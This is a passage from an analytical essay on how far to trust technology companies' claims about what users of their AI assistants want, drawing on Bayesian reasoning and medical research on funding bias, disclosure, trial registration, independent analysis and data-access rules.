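Bayes's rule shows how a discount differs from a dismissal. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that most users support a new feature. The company tests it and reports that they do. Say that it would report support 95 per cent of the time when support exists, and 50 per cent of the time when it doesn't. These rates are purely illustrative. Our new probability should be

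(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

Now suppose an independent group makes the same report. It also detects support 95 per cent of the time, but reports support by mistake only 10 per cent of the time:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.90

So the company's report should make us more confident, but by much less. If we dismissed it, we would stay at 50 per cent and ignore real information. Treating it as evidence that users dislike the feature would be a worse mistake, unless the company were more likely to report support when there was none than when there was some.

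The answer depends heavily on how often the source reports support that doesn't exist. The following table keeps everything else the same:

| Reports support when there is none | Probability of support after a favourable report | Probability of support after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 90% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |

Nobody knows which row fits a typical technology company. We shouldn't borrow a figure from medicine or food, because the funding effect is much larger in some fields, such as meat research, than in others. Estimates of the effect also don't measure how often a sponsor's claims are false, which the calculation requires. The evidence supports discounting companies' claims, but we can't tell from it how large the discount should be.

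The discount should also depend on the claim. It should be small for a count of messages and much larger for a claim about what users would want on reflection, for which the 80 per cent row may be more accurate.

Several favourable reports are stronger evidence than one, but perhaps not much stronger. If two reports from the company in the example could go wrong independently, the second would raise our probability from 66 to 78 per cent. But if both used the same misleading measure, such as time spent as a measure of satisfaction, the second would add almost nothing, and neither would further reports that used it.

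### Findings against the company's interest

People often give special credit to a company that publishes bad news about itself, and in the example this is partly justified. If the company with the 50 per cent error rate reports that users don't support the feature, our probability that they do should fall from 50 to 9 per cent, a much bigger change than its good news would produce. But the same report from the independent group would lower it to 5 per cent, so the company's admission is still weaker evidence.

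For the admission to count as stronger evidence than an independent report, we must also assume that the company hardly ever makes mistakes that hurt it. This is plausible, because staff who get an unwelcome result will probably check it several times before they accept it. If the company wrongly reports a lack of support 1 per cent of the time instead of 5, its bad news should lower our confidence that the support exists to about 2 per cent.

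Bad news from a company deserves no extra trust when reporting it helps the company. A developer that announces that people dislike long conversations seems to be admitting a failure, but if most of its users pay a flat fee, shorter conversations save it money. A company about to launch a new version gains from reporting that people were unhappy with the old one. If the news is already public, admitting it does no further harm and makes the company look candid.

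Authors can also soften disappointing results. Nestle discusses a trial funded by the Hass Avocado Board, in which adults with excess fat around the waist ate an avocado a day for six months. The authors said plainly that cognitive function didn't change significantly, then called for more research on whether avocados contribute to healthy cognitive ageing, particularly in other groups of people. Nestle regards this as positive spin. If so, it is fairly mild, since almost every paper calls for more research, and the main result deserves to be believed.

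Anthropic reported that users rated potentially distorting conversations more highly. This finding is credible partly because it is awkward for a company that relies on ratings, but publishing awkward findings may also help the reputation of a developer known for caution.

### The interests of critics

Anyone who discounts companies' claims should be willing to discount their critics' claims too. A rival gains if people believe the market leader's product annoys its users. A campaign group needs donations, and alarming findings probably bring in more of them. Academics want to publish surprising results, but those who study platforms may also have reasons to go easy on them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think some researchers may be less willing to publish work based on data they gathered without a company's permission, because they fear losing access to its data.

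Critics with nothing to gain personally can still be biased. Cope and Allison (2010) use the term "white hat bias" for distorting information to serve ends that people see as righteous. They looked at how later papers described two studies of sugary drinks and obesity. Each study had both statistically significant and nonsignificant results, so an author citing it could choose which to mention.

Most papers citing the two studies chose the results that made the drinks look bad. Lusk quotes the figures in *Do Scientists Mislead?*. Of the papers citing one study, 84.3 per cent exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on the drinks helps with obesity, and only four (3.5 per cent) understated it. Of those citing the other, 66.7 per cent exaggerated it and none understated it. FoodNavigator's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009) says the studies had 165 and 41 citing papers. But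 four papers can't be 3.5 per cent of 165, so the first set of percentages must refer to a smaller group of about 115. If the exaggerations were careless errors, we would expect more errors in the other direction.

FoodNavigator reports that Cope and Allison themselves declared grants, fees and donations from many food, drink and drug companies, among other sources, and that Cope had just accepted a job with a soy ingredients company. The American Beverage Association, the soft drink industry's trade body, publicised their findings in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. Allison said that none of his industry contacts had prompted the research. These interests should count only slightly against the findings, because anyone can compare the papers with the original studies, whereas a company's claim about its users is much harder to check.

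Righteous bias might explain the funding effect, which would mean that the independent studies are the distorted ones. Litman, Gortmaker and colleagues tried to test this in *Are All Conflicts Alike?*, using 133 articles on sugary drinks and health from 2001 to 2013. They found that 82 per cent of the independent articles reported harm, compared with 7 per cent of the industry-funded ones. Scientists had reached a consensus by the end of that period that the drinks are harmful, so Litman and colleagues conclude that the industry-funded articles erred. They also conclude that journals are wrong to treat financial and non-financial conflicts as equivalent.

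This is good evidence about sugary drinks, but the test isn't fully independent. Scientists formed their consensus largely by reading articles like these, so a bias that most independent researchers shared could have influenced that consensus. One of Litman's co-authors, Cara Ebbeling, also led one of the two drink studies that Cope and Allison said others had exaggerated. These problems don't make the conclusion wrong, but critics would raise problems like them if a drinks company had funded the work.

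Outside nutrition, the evidence that researchers' convictions change their results is disputed. Before the 71 teams analysed the immigration data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau report that teams in favour of immigration found it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and that five choices about the analysis account for about two thirds of the difference. But the difference in raw averages was small, and became large only after adjustment for things like the researchers' disciplines.

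*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) then reported that a coding error had excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant once the error was corrected. *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) rejects this criticism. A result that depends on four teams out of 71 is weak evidence either way. It would be unwise to assume that academics' politics distort their work as reliably as a sponsor's money seems to, or that they never do.

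The label "white hat bias" can also be applied too broadly. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* applies it to articles that cited a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19, of which 55.8 per cent mentioned only benefits and 6.4 per cent only harms. The writers may have been hoping for a treatment during a pandemic, but favourable articles also suited the drug's maker. A better example in the same entry is a study that linked vaping to heart attacks, although many of the heart attacks had happened years before the patients started vaping. The journal later retracted the study. Critics found the mistake because they could get the survey data the study used.

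Companies have usage data that most of their critics can't see. If a campaign group surveys an assistant's users and reports that they feel manipulated, the company can run its own survey with fairer questions. But if the company reports from its logs that users are happy, the group can't check the logs. A critic's claim may start out just as biased, but someone else is more likely to be able to correct it.

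When neither side can check the other, their claims may cancel out. Suppose that a campaign group is as biased as the company in the example, but in the opposite direction. It reports that users don't want the feature 95 per cent of the time when they don't, and 50 per cent of the time when they do. If the company says that users want the feature and the group says that they don't, the probability that they do returns to 50 per cent. If both say that users don't want it, that probability falls to 5 per cent.

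## Which conflict-of-interest safeguards carry over

Readers discount a company's claims about its users mainly because they can't check them. Medicine has tried several remedies for the same problem. Some give readers more information about who produced a finding, and others make the finding itself more reliable. Each addresses only some distortions, so a company could adopt one conscientiously and still mislead people.

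### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure means telling people about a conflict of interest so they can allow for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. Disclosure is inexpensive and seems hard to object to, but some experiments suggest it can leave people worse off.

The best-known of these is the coin-jar experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Students acting as estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from a metre away. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed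 accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In one group, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed that the adviser earned more for a high guess.

Cain gives the averages in his dissertation, which has the same title. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
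|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

When the note disclosed their interest, advisers raised their suggestions by $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, but only by about $2.50. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right by accident. People tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth even as individual guesses became less accurate. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance.

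A second experiment, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), makes the result more convincing. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh and kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 when their conflict of interest was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. The houses had sold for an average of $190,384, so disclosure raised the overstatement from 24 to 34 per cent. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

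The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount the advice and tried to compensate, or because they felt less guilty once the estimators had been warned. Loewenstein and colleagues report mixed evidence for the first reason, since some advisers became more cautious after disclosure. The evidence for the second is stronger, because people thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a disclosure.

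People are known to discount biased advice too little. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The answers still followed the figures, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

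Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse one. Among people advised to choose it, 52 per cent followed the advice when they didn't know about the conflict and 81 per cent when they did. Those who knew trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when somebody else disclosed the conflict or when people could choose in private. A note displayed by an AI assistant about its developer's costs might cause less embarrassment, but these experiments used human advisers.

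### When disclosure helps

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias under some conditions. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three examples. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, disclosure helped when people got feedback on the advice and advisers could build reputations. Church and Kuang found that it helped when people could penalise bad advisers, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients or patients first.

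Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew that the true value lay in a narrow range, and the feedback exposed the many who suggested values outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the penalty for bad advice was automatic once the other person had chosen to impose it. Real advisers can usually say, often truthfully, that they gave their honest opinion.

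This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the coin-jar experiments. The advisers who disclosed their interest suggested values $7.10 above their own private estimates on average, which means much of their exaggeration was probably deliberate. We learn little from either side's experiments about how disclosure affects people who sincerely believe their own biased advice, and sincere bias is the main worry about a company's analysts.

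The experiments suggest that disclosure works better when someone can catch the exaggeration. An outsider who can't see a company's logs is in much the same position as the estimators in the coin-jar experiment. Competition may help a little. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy found that compulsory disclosure could make matters worse even when advisers had reputations to protect, but might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

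### Whether readers discount sponsored findings

Doctors judging a drug trial know more about their subject than students guessing the value of a coin jar, so they may make better use of a disclosure. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how doctors respond to disclosures, using summaries of invented trials, some rigorous and some not. They randomly varied whether a summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named no funder.

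The doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials, and NEJM Clinician reports that they trusted NIH-funded trials most. But they trusted company-funded trials less, however rigorous the methods were. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods.

Large, careful trials deserve more trust than small, careless ones, but a reader can judge only the methods that the summary describes. Sponsored trials do about as well as others on the usual checks, yet they still favour their sponsors more often. It seems reasonable to discount even a careful trial somewhat if a company paid for it, though the doctors may have discounted some too much.

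Other readers have paid less attention to funding. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised study of general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a similar study of Dutch psychiatrists, disclosure made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they judged a trial to be. Psychiatrists who received money from drug companies or visits from their representatives found the trial more credible, so the readers most exposed to companies may be the least likely to discount those companies' findings.

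Researchers' behaviour also provides evidence. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) analysed citations to over 17,000 articles in seven medical journals. Articles with disclosed conflicts had more than two and a half times as many citations as the rest, apparently because companies work with the more successful researchers. To separate the effect of disclosure from that of quality, they looked at authors who disclosed a conflict for the first time. After the disclosure, citations to these authors' earlier articles fell by up to 7 per cent compared with articles by similar authors who disclosed nothing. The earlier articles hadn't changed, so the fall suggests that other researchers trusted their authors less.

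This discount is modest. The 7 per cent figure is for articles that didn't mention a conflict, so disclosure may reduce citations more for the article that contains it. We can't tell from citations whether researchers discounted by the right amount, or whether having to disclose led authors to do better or worse research.

### What a company could usefully disclose

When a company publishes a study of its own users, a statement that it paid for the study would add nothing, because the company's name is already at the top.

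In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that 28 per cent of 58,687 papers on language processing, the field behind today's AI assistants, had at least one author with a company affiliation. By 2024 the share had risen above a third. The field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics, doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest asking authors to make a simple statement or tick a box when they submit a paper. This would be useful for disclosing grants, shares and consulting work, which affiliations don't show, but it would tell readers less about an author who is plainly an employee of the company whose product the paper evaluates.

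A company can still disclose things that readers don't know, such as which result would benefit it and by how much. The developer of the lease assistant could say that it saves $200,000 a month if it concludes that its 100,000 subscribers prefer summaries. Critics could then see which result any bias would probably favor.

Another safeguard is disclosing who made the decisions. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends that trial reports name the funder and describe its role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. This seems wise, because in the studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues combined, exaggeration appeared only in analyses of funders' influence over the trial. For a company's study of its users, the equivalent would be disclosing whether the team that built a feature also chose the measures and ran the analysis.

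Neither kind of disclosure corrects a biased study. If the coin-jar experiments apply to companies, staff who have declared an interest may feel freer to present their results favourably. A company should therefore combine disclosure with a safeguard that makes exaggeration harder.

### Registration and full reporting

Registration means putting a study's question, measures and planned analysis on public record before anyone knows the results. Readers can then see which registered studies went unpublished and whether researchers changed their measures. This can reduce publication bias and limit researchers' freedom to adjust a study after seeing the results.

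In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship on a drug's apparent efficacy was significantly smaller after that year. The decline was gradual, which fits a policy that researchers took time to adopt. The effect was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

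Registration may not be the only reason the sponsorship effect fell. The registered trials took place about ten years later than the others on average, and a US law passed in 2007 required many trials to report their results. Attitudes to openness were also changing, and Oostrom says it is hard to separate these influences. Still, if unpublished trials caused most of the effect, it makes sense that it fell when such trials became harder to hide.

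A company can register a trial with an easy comparator and a convenient measure, follow the plan exactly and get the result it wanted. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) examined trials that three leading journals published between 2015 and 2019, well after the journals' new rule. The main result was positive in 82 per cent of the trials with any company money and 54 per cent of the others. The trials with company money were also more likely to use a placebo and to measure a surrogate outcome. A company that got a positive result may also simply have tested a good drug.

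Companies comply with reporting rules. Hughes and colleagues found that 78 per cent of industry-funded trials had posted results on the US registry, compared with 41 per cent of other trials. They suggest this may be because companies more often test new drugs, which come with stricter legal duties. A clear legal duty therefore seems to work on companies at least as well as on universities.

A plan is useful only if someone checks the report against it. Hughes and colleagues describe a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. A 2001 article reported that the drug worked significantly better than a placebo. Doctors could read the article but not the data behind it until 2015, when other researchers reanalysed the original data. They found that the drug was no better than the placebo on any of the measures specified in advance, and that it could have serious side effects, including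 suicide.

Hughes and colleagues also discuss the influenza drug Tamiflu, which governments stockpiled after company-funded trials suggested that it prevented serious complications. Cochrane's reviewers later found that 60 per cent of the patient data from the main treatment trials had never been published. The drug looked less effective once they accounted for the missing data.

To follow medicine's example, a company would have to register each study of its users that it might later cite, report the result whatever it was, and say how many similar tests it had run. This shouldn't be very difficult to administer, since a company has to record which users get which version in any A/B test. Enforcement would be harder, because drug companies wanted to publish in the journals that required registration, while a company can announce what its users want in a blog post. Oostrom notes that registries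 in economics, where registration is optional and measures are less standard, have arguably been less effective than those in medicine. Studies of users look more like economics in both respects.

### A sample entry

The following entry is for an imaginary study by the developer of the lease assistant.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When tenants ask for a comment on every clause, do they prefer a full review or a one-page summary? |
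| Company's interest | The summary saves about $2 per subscriber each month |
| Versions | A full review with the five riskiest clauses at the top, and a one-page summary of those five clauses |
| Participants | Subscribers picked at random from those who ask for every clause, until 2,000 have made a choice |
| Main measure | Each participant sees both versions for their own lease, in random order, and chooses one to keep |
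| Later measure | When participants move out, they see what each clause cost them and say which version they wish they had read |
| Decision rule | If at least 1,044 choose the summary, the company may say that these users prefer it; from 957 to 1,043, there is no clear preference |
| Result that counts against the summary | At most 956 choose it, or most participants who have moved out wish they had read the full review |
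| Action if that happens | Tenants who ask for every clause get the full review |
| Earlier evidence | Two previous tests of answer length, with all results attached |
| Other changes | A dated list of changes to the assistant during the study |
| Publication | Results of the main measure within 90 days and of the later measure after two years, whatever they are |

The thresholds allow for chance. If users had no preference, then in about 95 per cent of studies between 957 and 1,043 of the 2,000 would choose the summary. The company would wrongly claim a preference for summaries in about one study in 40.

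The choice of versions to compare matters as much as the numbers. The entry specifies a full review that puts the riskiest clauses first, because participants would prefer almost anything to forty pages of dense text. They see both versions because a tenant who gets only the summary can't know what it leaves out.

The main measure could still mislead. Some tenants might choose the full review just in case and never open it, while others might pick the summary because they are tired. The later measure comes closer to measuring a considered preference, but it will cover only tenants who have moved out and who reply. The company should report how many declined to answer each question.

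The list of other changes is there because Meta altered its product during a registered experiment in the 2020 election study. The line about what counts against the summary is probably the most useful, because without it the company could interpret any result as support.

### When a company has already seen the answer

Registration by companies is open to a serious objection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media companies can try out study designs in private. By the time a company registers a plan, it may already have picked the design most likely to give the result it wants.

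The damage depends on why the private tests differed. Suppose users are evenly split between the two kinds of review. The developer tries four designs on 200 people each, and in the most favourable one about 54 per cent choose the summary. If that was luck, a registered study of 2,000 new people will probably reveal it, because the share should return to about 50 per cent.

But suppose the four designs differ in how well they lay out the full review, and that 44, 48, 52 and 56 per cent of users would choose the summary under them. The average is still 50 per cent. If the developer registers the last design, about 1,120 of 2,000 people will choose the summary and the study will almost certainly pass its own test, as will any repeat of it. Registration with new participants protects against lucky results, but not against the choice of a favourable design.

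Registration may not even protect against chance findings if the company already has the data, because it could check the results before registering the study. Meta's partnership with the Center for Open Science has a similar problem. The center promotes the registration of research plans, and the academics who will analyse the data on teenagers don't work for Meta, but Meta has had the data all along. If its staff had already found that dieting posts did harm, the rule against requesting specific content would lead honest academics towards a reassuring result.

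Meta may not have done this, and privacy is a good reason to withhold data on what teenagers look at. But a plan the academics register can't show what Meta knew when it agreed to the terms.

Companies can reduce the problem by declaring every earlier test of the same question, collecting new data after registering, and letting a critic choose the comparator. Or they can register several reasonable designs and report all of them, which in the example would give an average close to 50 per cent. These steps still rely on the company to declare its private tests, so at some point an outsider has to look at its records.

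### Independent analysis

Registration still leaves the company's own staff to interpret the results. From 2005 to 2013, the medical journal *JAMA* went further for company-funded trials, requiring an academic statistician to analyse the data too if only the sponsor's statisticians had done so. The rule guarded against deception and motivated reasoning in the analysis, but it couldn't correct a bad choice of comparator or supply data the company had failed to collect.

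It is hard to say how well such a rule works, partly because companies could send their trials to other journals. The case for it is mostly indirect. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments were biased even when paid a flat fee, so a company should look for analysts who haven't worked on the product.

An outside firm could have a similar problem if it depended on the company for its next contract. The company could also switch firms until it found one whose methods suited it, a form of industrial selection. It would be better if someone else chose the analyst, or if the company at least committed to one before the study began.

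A cheaper step is for the company to give its analysts the data with the versions marked A and B, and reveal which was which only after they have written their conclusions. This won't always work, because the analysts might guess from the length of the answers, but any company could try it now. In *Biased advice*, Robertson (2011) recommends a similar blinding of experts, along with compulsory or subsidised second opinions. He concludes that people's decisions depend most on whether they have an unbiased adviser, but that they are poor judges of when they need one. If so, we shouldn't expect customers to demand independent studies of what they want.

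Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had advice from an unconflicted source. This seemed to happen only when people got both at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. So an independent analysis would probably do more good if it were published alongside the company's announcement than in a journal a year later.

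Medicine has also tried to exclude people with conflicts altogether. Leuz and colleagues note that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* once refused reviews or editorials by authors with relevant financial ties, but relaxed their bans because they couldn't find enough qualified authors without such ties. The US Food and Drug Administration had the same trouble with its advisory committees. A ban on company ties in research on AI assistants could quickly run into this problem, because many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the companies.

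### Joint funding

An independent analyst may still have to answer the question the company chose. Joint funding can address this. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has received money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. This arrangement is meant to prevent either side from controlling the research and to make the results hard for both to dismiss.

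An institute for research on users could work in a similar way. Several companies and a public body would pay into a fund, and a board that none of them controlled would choose the questions and the researchers. This would make it harder for a company to fund only convenient questions or researchers whose methods suited it. The companies would still have some influence if they could threaten to stop paying.

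But researchers who study users lack access to companies' products and records more than they lack money. Scientists can measure air pollution without a car maker's permission, but to find out why people stopped reading an assistant's answers, they need the developer's records or have to recruit users and observe them separately. A well-funded institute without access to the product could run good surveys, but it couldn't check a company's claims about its own experiments.

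### Access to companies' data

Companies that voluntarily give researchers access to data can also withdraw it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that most social media companies gave researchers extensive access in the mid-2010s, and they complain that technology companies now restrict the data that policymakers need.

A legal right to data is more secure than access granted at a company's discretion. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. National regulators decide on the requests, so the company doesn't choose which researchers get access.

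The law covers only part of what this kind of research needs. The researchers have to study "systemic risks" or what companies do about them. Those risks include serious harm to people's mental well-being, so a study of whether a feed harms teenagers could qualify. A study of whether people prefer short answers probably couldn't, unless the researchers could link it to such a risk. An AI assistant is covered only if it belongs to a service that meets the definition, which leaves out smaller developers.

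Access to records also doesn't let researchers run experiments. Even with the lease assistant's logs, they would need the developer's cooperation to show tenants both versions. But they could check whether the developer had described its own tests accurately, which alone would be a big improvement.

Outsiders can sometimes study users without the company's help, as Milli and colleagues did when they surveyed Twitter users. Someone could run a similar study of an AI assistant by recruiting subscribers, collecting their answers with their consent, and offering them alternatives. This is slower and more expensive than using the company's logs, but the company can't decide which results are published.

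### Outside evaluators for AI developers

Some AI developers already let outside groups test their models, mainly to find out whether the models could do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Testing what a model can do doesn't check a company's claim about what its users want, so an evaluator could approve a model as safe without ever seeing the evidence for that claim.

The two subjects overlap on manipulation. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to arrange independent evaluations, with some exceptions, and lists harmful manipulation as one of the dangers. An evaluator might well study whether an assistant distorts people's beliefs. But an assistant that returns one page instead of forty to save money isn't manipulating anyone on a large scale, so the evaluator would have no particular reason to examine that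 behavior.

Evaluators could also check for unreported tests with little extra work. Suppose a developer has run 200 tests of its assistant's answers and omitted 20 unfavourable ones from its public list. If an evaluator picks 20 tests at random from the developer's internal records and looks for each on the public list, there is about an 89 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. The evaluator doesn't need to judge what users want or repeat any experiments.

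This check works only if the internal records are complete and the auditor picks the sample. It would catch hidden tests, but not a misleading measure that the developer used in all 200. To catch that, the auditor would have to check whether the evidence for some of the developer's public claims, such as "users prefer shorter answers", could have shown the opposite. That takes more judgement, and an auditor paid by the developer may be reluctant to challenge its claims.

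### The safeguards compared

The evidence in this table comes mostly from medicine and laboratory experiments, so the ratings are less certain for studies of users.

| Safeguard | Distortion it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Can a company adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing who paid | None directly; it lets readers discount | Mixed: some readers discount, but advisers may exaggerate more | Yes, but readers usually know already |
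| Disclosing the size of the stake and who chose the measures | Hidden interests and influence | Little direct evidence | Yes |
| Registering the plan | Changing measures or analysis after seeing results | Moderate: Oostrom's sponsorship effect fell, but other rules changed too | Yes, though private trial runs weaken it |
| Reporting every test | Publication bias | Moderate and mostly indirect | Yes, but outsiders need to check the list |
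| Hiding version labels from analysts | Motivated reasoning in the analysis | Indirect | Yes |
| Independent analysis | Deception and motivated reasoning in the analysis | Indirect | No, it needs an analyst who doesn't depend on the company |
| Joint funding | Convenient questions and industrial selection | Little direct evidence | No, it needs other funders and an independent board |
| Legal access to data | Withheld findings and claims that nobody can check | Little direct evidence so far | No, though a company can offer access voluntarily |
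| Outside auditors of claims about users | Hidden tests and, with a wider task, misleading measures | Untested for this purpose | Partly: it can invite them, but shouldn't control what they examine |
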